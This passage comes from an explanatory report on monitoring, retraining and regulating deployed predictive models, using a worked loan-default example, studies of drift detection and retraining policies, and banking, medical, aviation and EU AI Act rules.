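- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make responses faster. Users preferred the better answers, and the company reversed the change on April 7.
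- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between uses of tools. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

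None of these changes affected customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API, so the same model could perform differently depending on which product people used.

OpenAI has received similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a week-long investigation found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when the software repeatedly summarized a long conversation to save space, which had become more common. Users were also connecting more tools. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used the agent.

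More faults followed in 2026. Editor J (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that in May the head of Codex blamed two bugs for GPT-5.5's worse performance in the product during the preceding two days. On June 2, Codex wrongly rejected some requests during an outage of more than two hours (OpenAI, 2026), a fault that is easier to notice than a slightly worse answer.

US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank has to set its own limits for such changes. It can ask the provider for a fixed model version and advance notice of new settings. A fixed version would not have prevented the August 2025 faults, which arose in the software and servers that ran the models.

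## Monitoring and retraining after deployment

Tests before launch cover only the conditions that someone thought to try, so a bank also has to monitor its loan model in use. It logs each application's inputs, the prediction, the decision and the model version. At regular intervals, perhaps every month, it compares recent entries with those from a reference period in which the model worked well, estimates the model's current performance and checks whether this is within the limits of its stability requirement. If not, the bank repairs the data, adjusts the model, trains a new one or goes back to deciding by hand.

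### Outcomes that arrive late

Estimating current performance is the hard step, because the true outcomes are usually missing when the bank needs them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A company may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and a subscription service knows a customer has left only after a period of inactivity.

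The bank counts defaults over twelve months, so it cannot fully check its predictions for this January's loans until next January. If steady earners began to default more today, the bank would lend for a year on wrong predictions before it had complete results for the first of those loans.

Partial results come sooner, but they are easy to misread. If half of all defaults happen in the first six months, a group of loans with a final default rate of 12% will show only 6% at that point, which looks better than the 8% the model predicted. The bank has to compare these loans with earlier loans at the same age.

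The inputs, by contrast, are available on the day someone applies, so most monitoring starts with them.

### The population stability index

Lenders most often compare inputs, or the scores a model produces from them, with the *population stability index* (PSI). They divide applicants into categories and calculate

PSI = sum over all categories of (p − p₀) × ln(p ÷ p₀)

where p₀ is a category's share in the reference period and p its share now. The index is zero if no share has changed. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old shares to the new ones plus the divergence in the other direction.

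When the share of irregular earners in the loan example rises from 20% to 40%, the index is

(0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 0.058 + 0.139 = 0.196

| Change | PSI | Average prediction | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More irregular earners | 0.196 | 11% | 11% |
| Half of irregular earners enter their income as steady | 0.081 | 6.5% | 8% |
| Steady earners default more | 0 | 8% | 12% |

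Here the index ranks the three changes in reverse order of severity. It is highest for the change that leaves every prediction correct and zero for the change that leads the bank to underestimate its defaults by a third.

The usual thresholds for the population stability index go back to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. Below 0.10 the bank does nothing, between 0.10 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it considers rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, point out that Lewis did not base these numbers on a defined size of shift or on chance variation. If nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (number of categories − 1) ÷ (number of applicants). With ten categories and 50 applicants, that average is 0.18, which is high enough to trigger an investigation.

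In their simulations with ten categories, the index passed 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 borrowers even though the population had not changed. When they shifted the population so that the true index was 0.1, it passed 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but almost never in samples of 500. They count the result for samples of 500 as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That is a little unfair to Lewis, because his rule calls for rebuilding only above 0.25 and a larger sample measures the true value of 0.1 more accurately. The more basic problem is that nobody has shown that an index of 0.25 is harmful or that 0.1 is not.

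An ordinary significance test would account for sample size but create the opposite problem. With 10,000 applicants, a rise in the share of irregular earners from 20% to 20.8% would count as significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore test whether any category's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, which the lender chooses. If every share stays within δ, the average default rate can change by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default rates. For the loan model with a tolerance of five percentage points, this limit is 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points. The lender can therefore relate δ to a change in the default rate, but only while the default rate within each category stays the same.

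The index also becomes infinite when a category appears in one period but not in the other, a technical defect noted in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023).

### Changed customers or faulty data

The bank cannot tell from an alarm about inputs whether its customers have changed or only its records of them. Leest and colleagues show why this matters with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. In one test they made users less active. In another they simulated a failed join (a fault in combining two database tables), which recorded half of the users as completely inactive. They then estimated the model's performance without using any new outcomes.

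They compared two established methods. *Importance weighting* reweights old cases until their inputs match the new ones, which is right if the population has changed. *Optimal transport* moves the inputs of old cases toward the new values and keeps their outcomes, which is right if only the way inputs are recorded has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

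| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for one cause, but under the other it does worse than assuming that nothing happened. When both causes were present, neither method beat that assumption.

The bank could make the same mistake after moving its application form online. The records now list 90% of applicants as steady earners, so importance weighting would estimate a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.0475 + 0.1 × 0.1600 = 0.059, an apparent improvement on 0.070. The actual score is 0.072, because the model now gives some irregular earners a 5% risk.

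Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change in old cases with known outcomes. If the bank knows that half of irregular earners now enter a steady income, it can relabel half of the irregular earners in its old records as steady earners. Scoring the model on the altered records gives 0.072. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. The method requires knowing what went wrong in the data, and it can't detect a change in how borrowers with the same true income behave.

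### Testing the loss itself

Once outcomes are known, the bank can monitor the model's errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should respond only to harmful shifts, which are those that raise the expected loss by more than a stated tolerance.

Repeating an ordinary test every month won't do, because false alarms add up just as they do when a bank checks many subgroups. Over three years of monthly tests on new data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 84%. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a *sequential test*, which allows the bank to look at the results as often as it likes. It raises an alarm at the first time t when

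Lₜ > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the model's expected loss in the reference period, and ε is the tolerance. Lₜ is a lower bound on the average expected loss since launch. With high probability, this lower bound holds at every time t at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but no assumption about how the data change.

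A simplified version for the loan model shows how such a test accumulates evidence. The bank will tolerate a default rate of up to 7% among steady earners and wants to detect a rise to 10%. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.10 ÷ 0.07 = 1.43 for each default and by 0.90 ÷ 0.93 = 0.97 for each repaid loan. If the true rate is 7% or less, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches the alarm threshold of 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate is 10%, the score reaches 20 after about 500 loans. A bank that makes 800 such loans a year takes seven to eight months to make that many, and then waits another twelve months for the outcome of the last one, so the alarm comes about 20 months after the change.

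In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, though it is arguably the one people notice least. How different the data look is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the change does.

An average since launch also responds slowly to late changes. If steady earners default at 5% for two years and then at 10%, the average needs another 16 months to reach 7%:

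(24 × 5% + 16 × 10%) ÷ 40 = 7%

Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This removes the delay but weakens the guarantee. False alarms will eventually happen, and the bank knows only that the average wait for one is at least 1 ÷ δ steps, where δ is each test's false-alarm rate.

### Tests that use few outcomes or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt this test for cases where outcomes are unavailable. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case, then monitor the share of cases with a high predicted error. The second model only has to sort cases roughly into high and low errors. On four public datasets it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet on new data usually at most a quarter of the cases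 it flagged had low errors.

False alarms stay under control if the share of cases that the second model wrongly flags does not rise after launch, but nobody can check this without outcomes. Detection has no corresponding guarantee. Under concept drift, the applications look the same, so the second model predicts the same errors as before and raises no alarm. The researchers created most of their test shifts by removing certain groups from the training data and gradually bringing them back, a change that is easier to see in the inputs.

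*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which tracks disagreement between models on new cases. It can provably detect deterioration, but only under assumptions about how the data change.

A small number of true outcomes removes much of the difficulty. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model supply provisional labels for all cases and use a few true labels to correct them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

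loss = provisional loss on unlabeled cases + (true loss − provisional loss) on labeled cases

Suppose the bank uses a language-model agent to classify applicants' incomes, and a second model marks 6% of 10,000 classifications as wrong. Staff check another 200 applications, chosen at random, and find errors in 9% of them. The second model had marked only 5% of these 200 as wrong, so the estimated error rate is 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. If the second model is good, the estimate is also more precise than one based on the 200 checks alone.

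This suits tasks where an organization can pay for labels, for example by having a radiologist read a sample of X-rays. It is less useful for predicting loan defaults, because the lender has to wait to see which borrowers default.

### Shift detection in seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried monitoring and updating together on the records of 143,049 patients. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. To detect shifts without using patients' outcomes, they compared the distribution of a model's outputs for recent patients with that for earlier patients.

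Some of the alarms would have been hard to predict. When two hospitals replaced a blood test for heart damage with a more sensitive one, the monitor detected no shift. But at another hospital, changes in how often staff ordered two other blood tests caused shifts, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The pandemic caused no detectable shift over the whole period, but a 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A monitor with a long window could have missed it.

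Monitors can also miss changes among patients when nobody recorded the relevant characteristics. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of a screening program that moves to hospitals with poorer imaging procedures. If the records don't describe image quality, the monitor has little data for detecting the change. An overall average can similarly hide fairness drift.

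Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged, and they report that it raised the AUC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. That figure is hard to believe because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model's AUC would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower. In the patient groups they describe, the model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.87. They also seem to have chosen the alarm threshold and the amount of recent data to use on the same months in which they compared the methods. The study is better evidence that such monitoring can detect real changes in hospital practice than of how much updating helps.

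### Leaving a model alone, recalibrating or retraining

If a bank's model becomes less accurate, the bank can *recalibrate* it, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but keeps the ranking, or *retrain* it on newer data. If steady earners became the riskier group, recalibration could not help because the ranking itself would be wrong.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared four policies on 1.35 million loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and followed it year by year from 2010 to 2018. One policy intervened only when the inputs had shifted, either retraining or recalibrating the model depending on the size of the shift and the model's recent errors. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and of recalibration at 1.

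| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act on an alarm | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. Acting on an alarm improved AUC about 60% as much as yearly retraining did, at about a quarter of the cost. Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but more erratic, because each adjustment fitted the previous year's defaults, including their random variation.

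The evidence that alarms make a model steadier than yearly retraining is weak. The difference in volatility is 0.002, measured over only nine years, and the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using those same years. The measure also counts improvements as volatility, so a model that is equally bad every year would score perfectly. Yearly retraining did slightly better when only year-to-year declines were counted.

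The alarm policy's reported cost is 12, but it retrained once and recalibrated twice, which comes to 7 at the stated unit costs. The other 5 units may be the initial training, which the other policies' costs do not include.

Rahman and Tabassum also assume that each year's outcomes are known by the end of that year, which is a larger problem for a real lender. LendingClub's loans ran for three or five years, so in January 2015 nobody could have known how most 2014 loans would end. A real bank would have had to retrain on older loans and would probably have gained less.

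*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compares policies that were allowed the same maximum number of retrainings, and favors retraining on a schedule. The study covers 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network traffic and LendingClub loans. One alarm triggered retraining when the recent error rate was high, and another when there was a statistically detectable change in the error rate. The table shows accuracy after the data changed, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

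| Data | Schedule | High-error alarm | Change alarm | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.658 | 0.611 | 0.581 | 0.505 |
| Network traffic | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.712 | 0.287 |
| LendingClub loans | 0.704 | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.489 |

The two alarms failed for opposite reasons. The high-error alarm often used up its allowed retrainings responding to random variation before the real change came. The other alarm was not sensitive enough and tended to miss gradual changes. Alarms had a slight advantage only when conditions kept switching back and forth, and that difference could have been due to chance.

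While a new model is being trained, the old one stays in use and no other retraining can start. When retraining took 520 steps and was scheduled every 500, half of the scheduled retrainings never happened. Yet slow retraining improved the high-error alarm's results after abrupt changes by 22 points, because it kept the alarm from triggering all its allowed retrainings too early.

When the model instead updated slightly after every case, the choice of retraining policy hardly mattered. On the loan data, accuracy was 0.715 with no full retraining and 0.702 with scheduled retraining. This finding is of little use to lenders, because Dasari assumes that the true outcome is known immediately after each prediction. Dasari also added artificial drift to the real data. Without retraining, the loan model then did worse than a coin toss, a much larger decline than Rahman and Tabassum found in loans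 from the same lender.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, scheduled retraining gave the best predictions overall. Rahman and Tabassum's alarm did better only on cost and, narrowly, on volatility, and they did not test the obvious low-cost alternative of scheduled retraining every four or five years.

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) compares a policy that learns from past results when an update is worthwhile with a schedule that updates about equally often. On flight delays, the learned policy had the highest F1 score, 0.21. However, about 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting that every flight will be late would score about 0.30. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on late and punctual flights, was close to 0.5 for every policy that updated the model, which is no better than guessing. The researchers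 also delayed the outcomes by up to ten batches of flights, and the F1 score rose slightly. Because the model predicts so poorly, this result is almost no evidence of how well the policy handles late outcomes.

Retraining also uses energy, which Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* for models that predict disk and job failures in data centers. Retraining only when a detector found a change used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, provided the detector was reliable. Retraining on only the most recent data used up to 25% less than retraining on the full history.

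When a lender must wait a long time to learn whether loans are repaid, retraining on a regular schedule is better supported than retraining in response to alarms, though the evidence is thin. Alarms are still useful for finding faults in the data, which the lender should repair before training a new model on it.

### Instability that retraining creates

Retraining a model can change the decision a borrower receives even if nothing about borrowers has changed. Suppose the bank retrains every year on that year's loans, 200 of which go to irregular earners, and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 22%. If the true default rate among irregular earners stays at 20%, the estimate will still exceed 22% by chance in about one year in five. For two versions trained on different years, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that one would accept all irregular earners and the other would refuse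 them all.

Training on three years of loans cuts the chance of crossing the cutoff to about one in ten, but it also includes data from older conditions. The bank can limit surprises by running each new version on past applications before release and counting how many decisions would change. Rahman and Tabassum note that a lender may also need to have its cutoffs approved again after a sudden shift in scores.

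Retraining also makes old decisions harder to reproduce. The ACPR advises archiving every model version, but to reproduce a decision the bank also needs the applicant's inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, the code that prepared them and the cutoff then in force. To rebuild a version from scratch, it also needs the training data and the random seed.

The most serious problem is feedback from the model's own decisions. Once an unlucky year pushes the estimate for irregular earners above 22%, the bank stops lending to them. The next year's records contain no irregular earners, so retraining cannot correct the mistake. The chance that this happens within five yearly retrainings is

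1 − 0.79⁵ = 0.69

A lender that wants to avoid this has to keep approving a few applicants at random, as Monedo did, and accept the losses.

In hospitals, if a model's warnings lead doctors to treat patients early and the patients survive, a model retrained on their records may learn that the warning signs are harmless, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of repeated updating, along with overfitting and *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it had learned from older data. In performative prediction, the model changes people's behavior, but feedback can distort the records even when behavior stays the same.

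### Rollback, fallback and retirement

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. It works for faults that the new version introduced, such as the instruction that Anthropic removed from Claude Code after four days. It does not help a loan model when the borrowers have changed, because the older version is even further out of date. It can also fail if the bank has since changed the format of its inputs. The bank has to decide whether to roll back mostly from early signs, such as an unexpected jump in refusals, because the defaults that would prove the new version worse take a year to appear.

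A *fallback* is a simpler procedure that takes over while the bank investigates or trains a replacement. According to Leest and colleagues, a typical response to a drop in performance is to switch to a fallback and warn those who rely on the predictions. The simplest fallback for the loan model would assign everyone the current average risk. Once steady earners default more often, this flat prediction has a slightly better Brier score than the old model. However, it does not distinguish between applicants, so it may be adequate for setting reserves but not for choosing borrowers.

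The bank could instead return to screening by hand, if it still has staff who know how. That would again change which applicants get loans, so the bank should mark the records from those months before training a model on them.

Sometimes the fallback is to stop using the model. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a widely used sepsis alert had to be switched off during the Covid-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to the change in patients.

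*Retirement* is the right choice when a newly trained model would also exceed the limit. Suppose the bank requires a Brier score of at most 0.100. Once steady earners default at 10%, the best possible score from income type alone is 0.104, so retraining cannot meet the requirement. The bank has to find a more informative input, justify a looser limit or stop using the model. It still needs to keep any retired version and its records for as long as customers can contest the decisions.

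## Stability requirements in banking, medicine, aviation and EU law

So far the bank has chosen its own limits for the loan model, and it could loosen them whenever the model came close to breaching them. Regulators can restrict that freedom, and some restrict it far more than others.

| Regime | What developers show before use | What they watch afterwards | Who decides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
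| US bank guidance | That the model performs as expected | Results against the bank's own thresholds | The bank | No |
| EU banks' capital models | That the model complies with capital law | Performance, stability and every change | The European Central Bank | The law does; the ECB's guide explains it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suitable data, accuracy and robustness | Performance over the system's lifetime | Usually the provider, subject to later checks | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
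| US medical devices | Safety and effectiveness, often by comparison with an existing device | Injuries, malfunctions and planned changes | The Food and Drug Administration | The law and each authorization do; guidance does not |
| EU aviation | Safe performance within stated operating conditions | Whether those conditions still hold | The EU Aviation Safety Agency | Certification rules do; AI guidance does not |

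### Guidance for US banks

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) describes good practice in general terms. Under this guidance, banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need forces them to start sooner, they restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

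Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with real outcomes and checks whether changes in products, clients or markets have affected it. If the results stay outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change. This helps when developers choose mild tests for their own models.

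A bank that ignores the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if its handling of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller ones that depend heavily on models.

The guidance applies only to "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic. It might therefore not cover the loan model, which consists of two default rates, although a wrong rate could cost the bank as much as an error in a neural network.

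The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and the handbook examiners had used for model risk. The regulators announced in the 2026 bulletin that they plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

### US supervision of AI agents

The April guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. If a bank uses an agent to classify applicants' incomes and a conventional model to predict their defaults, the guidance covers only the conventional model, even though its predictions depend on the agent's classifications.

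The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules suited language models poorly but objects to removing them without a replacement. When several agents work in one process, each agent's output becomes another's input, so an early mistake can spread.

In November, the OCC filled part of the gap by announcing a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the term a recent executive order introduced for AI (*Super Intelligence*, 2026). In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by the consequences of a failure, the authority the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight. By these criteria, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

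According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework lets banks choose thresholds that reflect a system's expected variability and monitor rare, harmful events as well as average performance. This suits agents, whose average scores can hide large differences between runs. A bank could track how often its agent changes an applicant's income type on a second attempt. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that measured only average accuracy would not violate it.

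### Capital models at EU banks

The largest banks in the euro area need permission from their supervisor, the European Central Bank (ECB), before they can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. The ECB (2025) reported that, as of June 2024, banks used such models to calculate about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures, the amounts on which capital requirements depend. A model that predicts too few defaults can leave a bank with too little capital to survive a recession, which is partly why the rules for these models are stricter than those for ordinary lending models.

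The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025 and kept it in the June 2026 edition. In that edition, the ECB (2026) explains how it applies the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which binds banks. The guide itself adds no new law. The machine-learning section covers complex models with many parameters and excludes logistic regression, so a model as simple as the one in the loan example would fall under the guide's general chapters.

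The ECB expects a bank's validators to test models on data from later periods and to check whether results depend on design choices or on randomness in training. The second check addresses D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies of a model trained with different random seeds behaved differently under new conditions. Banks also have to store those seeds and, for some methods, the order of the training cases, so that others can rebuild the model.

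Many small updates could move a self-updating model far from its approved version. Banks should therefore prevent the model from making material changes automatically and detect when minor changes add up to a material one. Material changes need new permission, and a significant change in how the model ranks borrowers counts as material.

Under EU Regulation 529/2014, a change is also material if it reduces the risk-weighted exposures that the model covers by at least 15%, or the bank's total for credit risk by at least 1.5%. Only reductions count, because the purpose is to protect capital. A new version that greatly overstated defaults would not meet either threshold, though it might be material for other reasons. The approval process guards against careless retraining, but can also keep an outdated model in use longer.

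The ECB expects banks to show that a model's benefits justify its complexity. If the relation between inputs and predictions is hard to follow, the bank should use explanation methods that show each input's contribution, overall and in individual cases. These explanations should be robust, accurate and specific enough to act on, and validators should review the methods at least once a year. Gan and colleagues' results suggest that many methods would not easily meet the robustness condition, because their rankings of inputs often changed when the researchers split the same data differently.

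If loan officers override a model's ratings unusually often, the ECB wants the bank to treat this as a strong sign that the model's design may be flawed. It also wants the bank to measure whether the overrides make the ratings more accurate.

### Weighing accuracy against supervisory cost

A more accurate model may be harder to validate and explain. Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez, in *Measuring the model risk-adjusted performance of machine learning algorithms* (2022), tried to put that cost into numbers. The two economists at Spain's central bank identified 13 risk factors that matter to supervisors and sorted them into statistics, technology and market conduct. They then measured a few of them:

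- For statistics, they used the number of settings in the model and how much its predictions varied with the size of the training sample.
- For technology, they used the algorithm's transparency and its training time, as a rough measure of its carbon footprint.
- For market conduct, they used the time it took to calculate SHAP explanations.

The weight of each category depends on how often regulatory documents on the model's intended use mention it. Statistical risks received more weight for capital requirements, and the other two categories received more for credit scoring.

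An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a model has a risk score of 2 for statistics, 4 for technology and 5 for market conduct. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for capital requirements, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for credit scoring, its total risk is

Capital requirements: 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.0

Credit scoring: 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.0

The same model would need a larger gain in accuracy to justify its use in credit scoring.

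Alonso Robisco and Carbó Martínez compared five types of model on one public loan dataset. Machine learning raised the AUC by up to 5%. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, offered the best balance of accuracy and risk. Deep learning did not necessarily predict better than either.

The framework makes the trade-off explicit, but its measurements are crude. The number of times a regulator mentions a requirement is a poor measure of its importance, because a regulator may mention an absolute prohibition once and a vague concern twenty times. SHAP's running time does not show whether its explanation is correct. Most importantly for stability, varying the sample size shows how much a model depends on its sample, but not how it will perform in a later year. A supervisor could improve the framework by replacing that measure with the loss of accuracy in an out-of-time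 test.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across industries, but its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include models that assess consumers' creditworthiness. The *provider* is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit model is a provider.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. A bank whose records cover only approved applicants would have to consider whether those records represent everyone the model will score. The article does not specify how representative the data must be.

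Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. For example, a lender would have to address such a loop if it retrained its credit model on its own approvals and the model gradually excluded applicants with irregular incomes.

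Article 72 requires providers to systematically collect and analyze performance data after release, throughout the system's lifetime, and to check that the system still complies. For credit models, the provider carries out the initial assessment itself, and authorities can investigate later. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

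The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, it moved the start from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was the lack of *harmonised standards*, technical documents that translate the law's general terms into specific steps. Once the EU has published the reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. Until a standard on accuracy and robustness is in place, each provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

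The transition rules could discourage maintenance. In general, a system on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that launched a model in November 2027 might therefore prefer to leave it unchanged, even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

AI software that counts as a medical device generally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For many devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Some clinical software is used without FDA authorization, including Epic's first sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted.

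A significant change to an authorized device normally requires a new application, which gives manufacturers a reason not to retrain. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

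A plan for a sepsis model might allow yearly retraining with the same input variables. The manufacturer could release the new version only if its AUC was at least 0.80 on a reserved set of patients and no more than 0.02 below the previous version's in any listed subgroup. Adding a new blood test as an input would fall outside the plan and could require another application. The manufacturer proposes the limits, and the FDA reviews them before anyone knows how the new version will perform.

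This makes the plan much stronger than one whose limit the company can set after seeing the results. The protocol still needs new test patients from time to time, to avoid adaptive overfitting and because the original group will become less like current hospital patients.

A change control plan also covers changes the manufacturer makes, but drift can occur without them. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may never produce an incident that anyone traces to the software. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in practice, detect drift and decide when to respond. The request, which closed on December 1, 2025, created no new duties.

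### Operating conditions in aviation

The AI guidance from the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from a machine-learning component's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it is designed to function as intended. For a camera system that recognizes runways, the domain might include daylight, visibility above five kilometers, certain approach angles and paved runways. Developers then have to show that their training and test data cover this domain, including unusual combinations such as low sun on a wet runway.

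EASA expects the system to monitor in flight whether its inputs and outputs stay within their limits, so that the crew or another system can take over if they do not. Its guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service, so the model does not change between flights.

A lender could define a similar domain for its model, such as the regions where it now lends and unemployment of up to 10%, but the approach works better for recognizing runways. The main danger there is covariate shift, because fog immediately changes the image but not whether it shows a runway. In lending, borrowers with the same recorded incomes may begin to default more often, and a monitor that checks only whether applications fall within the domain will not detect the change.

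Aviation also has some of the strictest numerical limits in engineering. For large airplanes, a failure that would be catastrophic should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show this. Even with no failures at all, 95% confidence would require

−ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion flight hours

A thousand aircraft would have to fly without a break for about 340 years to show that a system meets the limit. Engineers therefore combine components so that one can detect another's errors. If a vision model made a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and an independent monitor missed one such error in 10,000, the combined rate would be one in a billion hours, which meets the limit. If fog affected both, they would not be independent and the calculation would be wrong.

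EASA's AI guidance is not binding, but the agency is turning it into a formal part of its rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The EU has to take the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, but those duties do not apply directly to certified aircraft systems.

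### Interpretability, changing data and bias

| | Interpretability | Changing data | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | One possible way to assess a model's design | Monitoring of clients, products and markets | Not mentioned |
| ECB guide | Explanations when a model's workings are hard to follow | Out-of-time tests and monitoring for drift | A search for sources of bias in the input data |
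| AI Act | Users must be able to interpret the output | Consistent performance and lifetime monitoring | Providers must look for harmful bias and reduce it |
| FDA guidance | Clear information for users | Advance approval of planned changes | Results for relevant patient groups |
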